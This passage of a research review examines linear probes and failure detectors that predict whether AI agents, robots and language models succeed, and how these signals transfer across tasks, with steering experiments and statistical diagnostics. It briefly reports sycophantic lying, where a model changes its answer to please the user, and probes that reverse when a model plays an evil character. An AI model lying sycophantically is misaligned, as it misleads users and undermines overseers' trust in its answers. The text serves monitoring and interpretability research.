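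### Between coding, web, mathematics and tool use

A limited literature search found no study that trained a success probe on agent runs in one of these domains and tested it unchanged in another, though one may exist under a name the search missed. Researchers who study several environments usually train a separate probe for each one, as Ruan and colleagues did for crafting, shopping and household tasks.

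Some related work uses the term "value probe", from reinforcement learning, where the value of a situation is the reward an agent can expect from there on. *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models* (2026) trained such a probe on MATH500, a set of competition problems, and applied it to the school word problems in GSM8K. In both datasets the model gives a single answer to a math problem, so they differ much less than coding and shopping tasks do.

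However, one of the paper's tests uses a probe in a way that would be useful for agents. This second probe, which the paper calls a "dopamine" probe, scores individual reasoning steps to guide a search for a solution. With a probe trained on MATH500, the search solved 94.4% of the GSM8K problems, compared with 90.7% for random selection and 92.8% for an existing step-scoring method. If the search chooses among candidate steps for the same problem, recognising hard problems gives it no advantage, so the gain would have to come from telling good steps from bad ones.

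The agent version of this test would use a probe trained on coding runs to choose between possible next actions in a shopping environment. If its choices were better than chance, the transferred signal could not be task difficulty alone. The signal could still be a simple preference, such as for shorter actions, so a rule based on action length should be tested in the same way.

### Failure detectors for robots

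More evidence on transfer between tasks comes from robotics. Many robots now run on vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. Like language-model agents, these robots act over many steps and can fail partway through. Their environments are much more alike than coding and shopping are, so this is only indirect evidence about language-model agents.

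Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ActProbe*, built a failure detector that reads the robot's planned actions instead of its activations. Many robot models plan a short sequence of actions, carry out the first few and then plan again, so consecutive plans overlap. ActProbe measures how much the model has changed its mind about the overlapping part:

inconsistency = average of (old planned value − new planned value)²

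For example, if the old plan moves a joint by 0.2 and then 0.3, and the new plan moves it by 0.5 and then −0.1 at the same two moments, the differences are 0.3 and 0.4 in size. The inconsistency is the average of their squares, (0.09 + 0.16)/2 = 0.125. ActProbe also measures the overall size of the planned movements, because large corrections often come before a failure. A small neural network uses both numbers, along with the elapsed time and the task description, to estimate the probability of failure.

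Huang and colleagues compared ActProbe with SAFE, a published method that uses the model's hidden states. The table shows AUROCs for familiar tasks and tasks left out of training. The SAFE results are for the version that performed best overall.

| Robot model and simulator | SAFE, familiar tasks | SAFE, new tasks | ActProbe, familiar tasks | ActProbe, new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π₀, LIBERO | 0.773 | 0.589 | 0.801 | 0.714 |
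| OpenVLA, LIBERO | 0.809 | 0.679 | 0.763 | 0.738 |
| GR00T, RoboCasa | 0.742 | 0.615 | 0.774 | 0.763 |
| π₀.₅, RoboCasa | 0.737 | 0.710 | 0.700 | 0.738 |
| Average | 0.765 | 0.648 | 0.760 | 0.738 |

SAFE and ActProbe perform about equally well on familiar tasks. On new tasks, SAFE's score drops by an average of 0.12 and ActProbe's by 0.02. Huang and colleagues suggest that hidden states mix the appearance of a scene with the robot's behaviour, so a detector trained on them learns details of particular scenes. A probe on a language model could learn details of a repository in the same way.

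The detectors' absolute scores may be too high. Each detector's rating of a run is the highest value it gives during the first quarter of that run, so the run's final length may leak into the rating, as it does for language-model monitors tested this way. This leak can help both detectors, so it matters less when comparing them.

Huang and colleagues also measured transfer among five categories of RoboCasa task. For every target category, the best source was either pick-and-place tasks, turning appliances on or off, or opening doors and drawers. They attribute this to the variety of fine movements in these categories, which exposes the detector to more ways a task can fail.

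Adding pick-and-place tasks to the training data one at a time improved results on held-out tasks from all five categories, and training on the full set gave an average AUROC of 0.86. Each new task also added 50 runs, so the improvement could come from more varied tasks, more data, or both. Keeping the total number of runs fixed would separate the two effects.

ActProbe's signal depends partly on the task. When ActProbe received the description of a task from a different category, its AUROC fell from 0.823 to 0.400 on coffee-making tasks and from 0.830 to 0.491 on opening tasks. The same inconsistency or movement size can apparently mean different things in different tasks. A success probe for language-model agents might have a similar problem if, for instance, uncertainty were normal early in a web search but a bad sign during a simple file edit.

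Huang and colleagues could also apply a detector trained on GR00T to a different model, π₀.₅, because ActProbe uses actions rather than model-specific activations. The detector reached AUROCs of 0.58 to 0.70 across six categories.

A small test on a physical robot was less convincing. ActProbe's predictions were right for 11 of 24 attempts, compared with 5 for SAFE, but coin tosses would be right for 12 on average.

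In *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift*, Mahato and Ren (2026) covered part of a robot's camera image with a black rectangle, which lowered the robot's success rate from 57% to 17%. They trained a linear probe on the model's activations to recognise the steps shortly before a failure, then applied it to runs in which they had shifted the camera image instead.

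| Method | Covered image (as in training) | Shifted image (no retraining) |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.972 | 0.689 |
| Difference of means | 0.654 | 0.635 |

The logistic regression loses most of its advantage over chance, even though the robot, the tasks and the starting positions are the same. The difference of means had only a small advantage to begin with, and it falls only slightly.

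The 0.972 is probably inflated, which exaggerates the drop. Mahato and Ren point out that the training and test runs use the same tasks, starting positions and random seed. Some test runs with a covered image may therefore be nearly identical to training runs. Shifting the image changes what the robot does, so those runs are less likely to be near-copies. Training another probe on shifted images and testing it on new starting positions would show how much signal the original probe could have recovered.

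The labels also depend on knowing when the failure happened. Mahato and Ren scored only failed runs, and labelled the last 15 steps up to the recorded failure as positive. When their software detected no specific mistake, they recorded the failure at the moment the robot ran out of time. In those runs, a probe can do well just by recognising that the run has gone on long.

A live monitor also has to avoid false alarms. Mahato and Ren set a warning threshold at the 95th percentile of the probe's scores on runs with an undisturbed camera. Even on those runs, the probe gave an average of 3.32 separate warnings per run.

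## What transfer or its failure shows about shared representations

A probe can transfer poorly even when the model has a signal of success that works in every environment, because a probe trained in one environment also learns features that predict success only there. Poor transfer therefore doesn't prove that the model represents success separately in each environment.

### A shared signal combined with local ones

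Suppose that in environment e, successful runs differ on average from failed runs by the vector

d_e = a·s + b·u_e

Here s marks success in every environment, and u_e marks it only in environment e. In coding, u_e might reflect passing tests, and in shopping, a matching product page. All these directions have length 1 and are at right angles to each other. The activations also vary randomly, with a variance of 1 in every direction. The best linear probe for environment e then points along d_e, and a probe with weights w, tested in environment t, has an AUROC of

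Φ(w·d_t / (√2 · ‖w‖))

Φ(z) is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below z. The √2 is there because AUROC compares two runs, each with its own random variation.

If a = 1 and b = 2, the local signal is twice as strong as the shared one. The coding probe has length √5 and scores Φ(√5/√2) = 0.94 on coding runs. On shopping runs, only the shared part helps, so the probe scores Φ(1/√10) = 0.62. The cosine similarity between the coding and shopping probes is 1/5 = 0.2. A probe that pointed along s alone would score 0.76 in every environment. The coding probe does worse than that on shopping runs because it also responds to u_coding, which is unrelated to success there.

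Training on k environments averages their directions. This keeps s at full strength and divides each local part by k, so the AUROC in a new environment is

Φ(a² / √(2(a² + b²/k)))

| Training environments | AUROC in a new environment |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.62 |
| 4 | 0.69 |
| 16 | 0.74 |
| unlimited | 0.76 |

Azizian and colleagues inferred from low cosine similarities and weak transfer that truthfulness is specific to each task. The same inference would be wrong in this example. A shared signal alongside local ones would produce gains like those Liu and colleagues got from training on 41 datasets.

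A joint probe can do well on the environments it was trained on even if they share nothing. With a = 0, a probe trained on four environments would score 0.76 in each of them but 0.50 in a fifth environment.

Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* that models have truth directions at every level of generality. They tested Llama-3.3-70B on five kinds of truth: definitional, empirical, logical, fictional and ethical. Probes trained on one kind worked on the others, but did little better than chance (AUROC about 0.55) on sycophantic lying, where the model changes its answer to agree with the user. A probe trained on all the domains together did well on all of them, which Ying and colleagues take as confirmation that general directions exist.

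But that probe had seen every domain in training, so it could be a sum of local directions, a possibility they raise. Leaving out one domain at a time would test this. They did train a probe on four kinds of truth and test it on sycophantic lying, where it scored 0.62. The same test gave 0.74 in the base model, before the training that turns it into an assistant. So later training can apparently make a signal less widely shared.

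### Measuring the angle between two probes

Ordinary cosine similarity can also make two probes look more different than they are. It counts every entry of the weights equally, although activations vary a lot along some directions and hardly at all along others. Weights on a nearly constant entry have almost no effect on a probe's ranking. Ying and colleagues therefore weight the cosine by Σ, the covariance matrix of the activations in the target domain:

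cos_Σ(w₁, w₂) = w₁·Σw₂ / √((w₁·Σw₁)(w₂·Σw₂))

Suppose the activations have two uncorrelated entries with variances 1 and 0.01, and two probes have weights (1, 3) and (1, −3). Their ordinary cosine is −0.8, so they look almost opposite. The cosine weighted by the variances is (1 − 0.09)/(1 + 0.09) ≈ 0.83, and the probes rank most runs similarly.

Across pairs of domains, the weighted cosine explains 98% of the variance in transfer AUROC, compared with 56% for the ordinary one. Ying and colleagues leave the reason for this close fit to future work, but much of it follows from the formulas. Write each AUROC as Φ(z). If activations are roughly normal, with the same covariance for both classes, and the target's own probe is the best linear one, then

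z of the transferred probe = cos_Σ × z of the target's own probe

In the example with a = 1 and b = 2, this gives 0.2 × 1.58 = 0.32, and Φ(0.32) is 0.62, the transfer score. The weighted cosine is therefore close to a restatement of the transfer result. It also requires a probe trained on the target's labels, so it can't predict transfer to an environment without labels. Its main use is to show that a low ordinary cosine is poor evidence of separate representations.

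### Diagnosing a failed transfer

Even when two environments share a signal, transfer can fail because the local signal is strong or because the covariance changes. Suppose the variance along u_coding is 4 for shopping activations and 1 for coding activations, perhaps because technical product descriptions affect the same direction. The coding probe's AUROC on shopping then falls from 0.62 to 0.57. If shopping activations didn't vary along u_coding at all, the AUROC would instead rise to 0.76.

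The training data can also make it impossible for a probe to tell two signals apart. In *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026), a truth probe fitted only on conversations with an ally fails completely on conversations with a rival, while a probe fitted on both kinds recovers the truth perfectly from the same layer. Presumably the model tells the ally the truth, so a probe trained only on those conversations can't distinguish what is true from what the model is about to say. Coding runs could have the same problem if the agent always stops once the tests pass, because "the program works" and "I am about to stop" would then coincide.

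Labels may also mean different things in the two environments. Ying and colleagues built a dataset in which the prompt asks the model to pretend to be dishonest, so a true statement breaks the instruction and counts as a lie. A probe trained on it scored about 0.28 on ordinary truth, far enough below 0.5 to suggest that the probe partly tracks literal truth with the sign reversed.

| Reason for failure | Check | Repair |
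|---|---|---|
| Strong local signals | See whether the AUROC in a left-out environment rises with the number of training environments | Train on several sources |
| Changed covariance | Compare how widely the probe's scores spread in the two environments | Refit on a few target labels |
| Wrong layer or token position | Train target probes at several layers and positions to see where success is readable | Choose the layer and position on a third environment |
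| Different label meaning | Score a sample of target runs by the source's rule | Relabel the runs, or limit the claim to what both labels measure |
| Shifted scores | Check whether AUROC is good while decisions at the old threshold are poor | Reset the threshold |

Resetting the threshold can't improve AUROC, so it helps only if the probe's ranking of runs already transfers. Refitting can improve the ranking, but a refitted probe may succeed by learning a signal specific to the target environment. To test for a shared representation, researchers should compare it with a probe trained from scratch on the same target labels. If refitting a coding probe on 40 labelled shopping runs gives an AUROC of 0.80, and a probe trained from scratch needs 200 to match it, the coding probe contained something useful about shopping. With only 40 labels, the refit should penalise changes to the coding probe's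 weights, because thousands of unconstrained weights would fit the noise.

### Diagnosing a successful transfer

A probe can also transfer even when the environments share no signal that a run is going well. The best-documented reason is that the probe picks up task difficulty. For example, the probe that Bulut reconstructed did well across problems but was at chance among attempts at the same problem.

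| Reason for success | Check | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Task difficulty | Compute within-task AUROC in the target | Train on comparisons between runs of the same task |
| Run length | Apply a length rule fitted in the source, and compare runs at the same turn with similar token counts | Match lengths in the training data |
| Error messages | Compare runs that have received the same number of errors | Train on steps before the first error |
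| General confidence | Compare runs whose tokens had similar average probabilities | Use the token probabilities directly if the probe adds nothing to them |

Error messages deserve more attention in agent studies. A failed command in a terminal and a failed search in an online shop can both return text containing "error" or "not found". A probe that detects such text would transfer well between the two environments. It would even pass a test that compares runs of the same task, because those runs differ in how many errors they produce. A researcher could get the same signal by searching the log for those words.

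General confidence is harder to classify, because different environments can share it. But it concerns the next few words, and an agent can be very sure of the text of a wrong edit. Whether it counts as a representation of success depends on the researcher's claim. It may be good enough for early stopping, but it is much weaker evidence that the model tracks whether it is achieving its task.

### Whether the model uses the information

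Even a signal that passes all these checks may have no effect on behaviour. Researchers test for an effect by changing the activations while the model runs. With ŵ as the probe's direction scaled to length 1, they can add to it or remove it:

adding: h′ = h + αŵ

removing: h′ = h − (h·ŵ)ŵ

Removing the probe's direction, ŵ, from the model's states makes the probe give every state the same score. If removing ŵ also changes behaviour, the model was relying at least partly on it. If adding ŵ changes behaviour much more than adding a random vector of the same length, something later in the network responds to ŵ or to something that overlaps with it.

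Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, conclude that a model's internal signal of its own errors is "diagnostic, not causal". Their probes read the last token of solutions to mathematics problems by nine models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. For Qwen2.5-3B, the probe's AUROC was 0.953 on 200 new problems. After the first step, it was 0.787, compared with 0.590 for a classifier given only the text of that step. The model expressed almost no doubt, rating its confidence at 4.55 out of 5 for wrong solutions and 4.87 for right ones.

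They then tried to use the signal to improve the model's answers. The percentages are shares of problems solved.

| Intervention | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Pushing activations against the error direction, at five strengths | 53% → 47–56% | 60% → 60–64% |
| Choosing among 12 solutions by probe score instead of at random | 56% → 62% | 72% → 70% |
| Asking for a correction only when the answer was in fact wrong | 60% → 61% | 70% → 71% |
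| Replacing activations with those from a correct solution | 65% → 35% | 33% → 33% |
| Subtracting the error direction on problems with mixed outcomes | 65% → 61–65% | 33% → 47% |

These results are much weaker evidence against a causal role than the paper's title suggests. Choosing among finished solutions changes nothing inside the model, so it tests whether the probe can tell good solutions from bad ones to the same problem. The probe's poor results there suggest that much of its pooled AUROC reflects differences between problems. But in a separate check, wrong solutions got higher error scores than right ones to the same problem. If the scores are roughly normal, the gap was equivalent to a within-problem AUROC of about 0.65 to 0.69 for three of the four models, but only about 0.54 for Qwen2.5-14B.

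The correction test doesn't measure a causal role either. Accuracy rose by only one point even though the trigger was always right, so the limit was the model's ability to correct itself. Replacing whole activation vectors also brings in everything else they encode about another piece of text. Blending the two solutions half and half cut the 3B model's accuracy to zero, probably more because the mixed states were incompatible than because of the error direction.

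The most relevant test is pushing against the direction or subtracting it, and the results are mixed. For the 7B model, subtraction raised accuracy from 33% to 47%, although the paper counts this as a failure. All the 7B figures for this test are consistent with a sample of 15, so the gain may be only two more correct answers.

The probe may also be detecting unfinished solutions. The study's highest AUROC, 0.977, was for Qwen2.5-72B, which solved only 33% of its problems, while the 7B model solved 62%. Solutions were limited to 512 tokens. If the larger model often reached that limit, a probe at the last token could easily detect the cut-off solutions, and steering against that signal would not improve the reasoning.

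Accuracy may be the wrong outcome to measure in steering experiments. A model that represents "this is going badly" might use that estimate to decide whether to check its work, start again or ask for help, but changing the estimate wouldn't give it mathematical skill it lacks. For an agent, a more useful measure would be whether steering changes how often it reruns tests or gives up. Applying the direction learned from coding runs to shopping runs would then test whether a shared signal affects behavior in the same way in both.

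Steering studies of related signals also have mixed results. Ying and colleagues steered Llama-3.1-8B on 1,024 factual questions. Domain-specific directions raised the odds of the right answer over a wrong one by about 5% on average, while the general direction lowered them by about 7%. A general direction may therefore be useful for monitoring without being part of what produces truthful answers. However, their general direction also reflects sycophantic lying, which the factual questions don't involve, so the test favours the domain-specific directions.

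In *The Truth Was Never Gone*, steering weakly along the direction fitted on both kinds of conversation had no consistent effect on whether the model told the rival the truth. By contrast, *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models* reports causal evidence for a small set of "value neurons" that predict how much reward the model can expect. *On Reasoning Correctness Directions* (2026) describes a more careful design for such tests. It generates new text for every intervention, counts answers that steering makes worse as well as those it improves, and measures the effect on both the next step and the final answer.

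### Predicting success and pursuing it

Even if a success signal is shared across environments and affects behaviour, that wouldn't show that the agent has a general goal of succeeding. A model can predict success without valuing it, for example when it reads a log of another agent's run and judges that the run will fail. A shared signal might also help the agent carry out its current instructions without influencing which outcomes it favours.

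A general goal also doesn't require a signal shared across environments. An agent trained on coding and shopping might keep working until the tests pass in coding and until the product matches the request in shopping. It would pursue success in both, but a linear probe would find only signals specific to each environment.

A better test is to change the agent's goal. For example, an agent that is normally told to fix a bug could on some runs be told to write a test that exposes the bug and leave the code alone. A probe for working code would give a fixed program a high score under both instructions, but a probe for progress towards the current goal would give it a low score when the agent was told only to write the test.

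Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, ran this kind of test on preferences between tasks. They repeatedly had Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-3.5-122B choose between two tasks, and used the choices to give each task a score μ, where a larger gap between two scores means a more consistent choice. A linear probe then predicted μ from the model's activations after it had read a single task. For Gemma, the predictions correlated with the scores at 0.87 on new tasks and 0.83 on topics left out of training.

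Such a probe could still predict the model's choices by detecting only the task's content, for example if the model tends to choose mathematics problems and the probe detects mathematics. To test this, the researchers kept the tasks fixed and changed the model's preferences with prompts such as "You adore cheese" or "You hate cheese". Changes in the probe's scores for cheese-related tasks correlated closely with changes in the model's choices (r = 0.95). The correlation remained high (r = 0.86) when the liked or hated subject appeared in an unrelated kind of task, such as a mathematics problem about cheese.

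The researchers also had the models play characters. Gemma's probe normally rates harmless tasks 4.52 points above harmful ones, but when the model played an evil character, the probe rated the harmful ones 1.15 points higher. A probe on text embeddings of the same conversations did not reverse, which suggests that the activations contain more than the content of the text. The reversal appeared only for Gemma, and only when the researchers read the activations after a response that carried out the task. In the other conditions, the gap shrank but did not reverse.

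The results across characters look a lot like the shared-plus-local model. Probes trained on one character's preferences predicted those of other characters with an average correlation of about 0.44, although the ordinary cosine between the probes averaged only 0.09. With the data held at 2,000 tasks, training on four characters instead of one raised the correlation on new characters from 0.49 to 0.71. There was also a clear local part, because a probe applied to a new character's activations gave predictions that resembled the preferences of the character it was trained on (0.67) more than those of the new one (0.43).

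The researchers steered Gemma by adding the direction to the tokens of one task and subtracting it from those of the other. As they varied the strength, the chance that Gemma chose the first task went from about 1% to 99%. Random directions had no such effect. An earlier account of the project, *Models have linear representations of what tasks they like*, found a shift of only about 17 percentage points, using a direction from layer 31. In the later study, steering worked best at layer 23 and prediction at layer 32, so a weak steering result can mean that the researchers intervened at the wrong layer.

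Removing the preference direction from Gemma left 98 to 99% of its choices unchanged. The model may have other signals that serve the same function. Removing random directions changed more choices, which is odd if the preference direction matters. This may be because the random removals took away more of the activation, since the test matched the directions' lengths but not the amount removed.

The probe predicted preferences better on Qwen than on Gemma, but steering along its direction barely changed Qwen's choices. In a pilot with ten pairs of tasks, steering at strengths like those used on Gemma shifted Qwen's choices by at most 6 percentage points, compared with 94 on Gemma. Much greater strengths shifted them by no more than 17 points. A probe can therefore predict preferences well in two models even when steering along its direction has a strong effect in only one of them.

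Even Gemma's results don't point to a single general goal. Steering in the same direction made the evil character more evil and a contrarian character more contrarian, but did not increase evil behaviour in the ordinary assistant. Gilg and colleagues found no clear set of preferences underlying all the characters. The model seems to reuse part of one mechanism for representing preferences, while the preferences themselves depend on the role. A shared success signal in an agent could similarly track progress towards whatever the prompt asks for.

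### Why transfer is still some evidence

Transfer is still informative. In a space with thousands of dimensions, a direction learned from code is unlikely to separate good shopping runs from bad ones by chance. If it does so among runs of the same task with similar lengths, error counts and token probabilities, explanations other than a shared signal become much less likely.

A successful transfer test with those controls is also stronger evidence than a failed one. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose a researcher sees a 30% chance that an agent has a shared signal for how a run is going. If the signal exists, the test has a 50% chance of finding transfer, since local signals may hide it. If it doesn't, some overlooked cue produces transfer 10% of the time. By Bayes' rule, a successful test raises the probability of a shared signal from 30% to 68%, while a failed one lowers it only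 to 19%. Without controls, difficulty or length might produce transfer 40% of the time even when there is no shared signal, and a successful test would then raise the probability only to 35%.

Transfer is weaker evidence for general goals, but it would be informative in an environment missing from the agent's own training. An agent that pursued success only through local signals would need to learn one for each environment, so it could not have learned one for that environment. If a probe trained on familiar environments tracked progress in a completely new one, and steering along the probe's direction changed when the agent persisted or gave up there, separate learned signals would be a poor explanation. The agent would need a more general way to tell whether it was making progress, even if the goal itself came entirely from the prompt.
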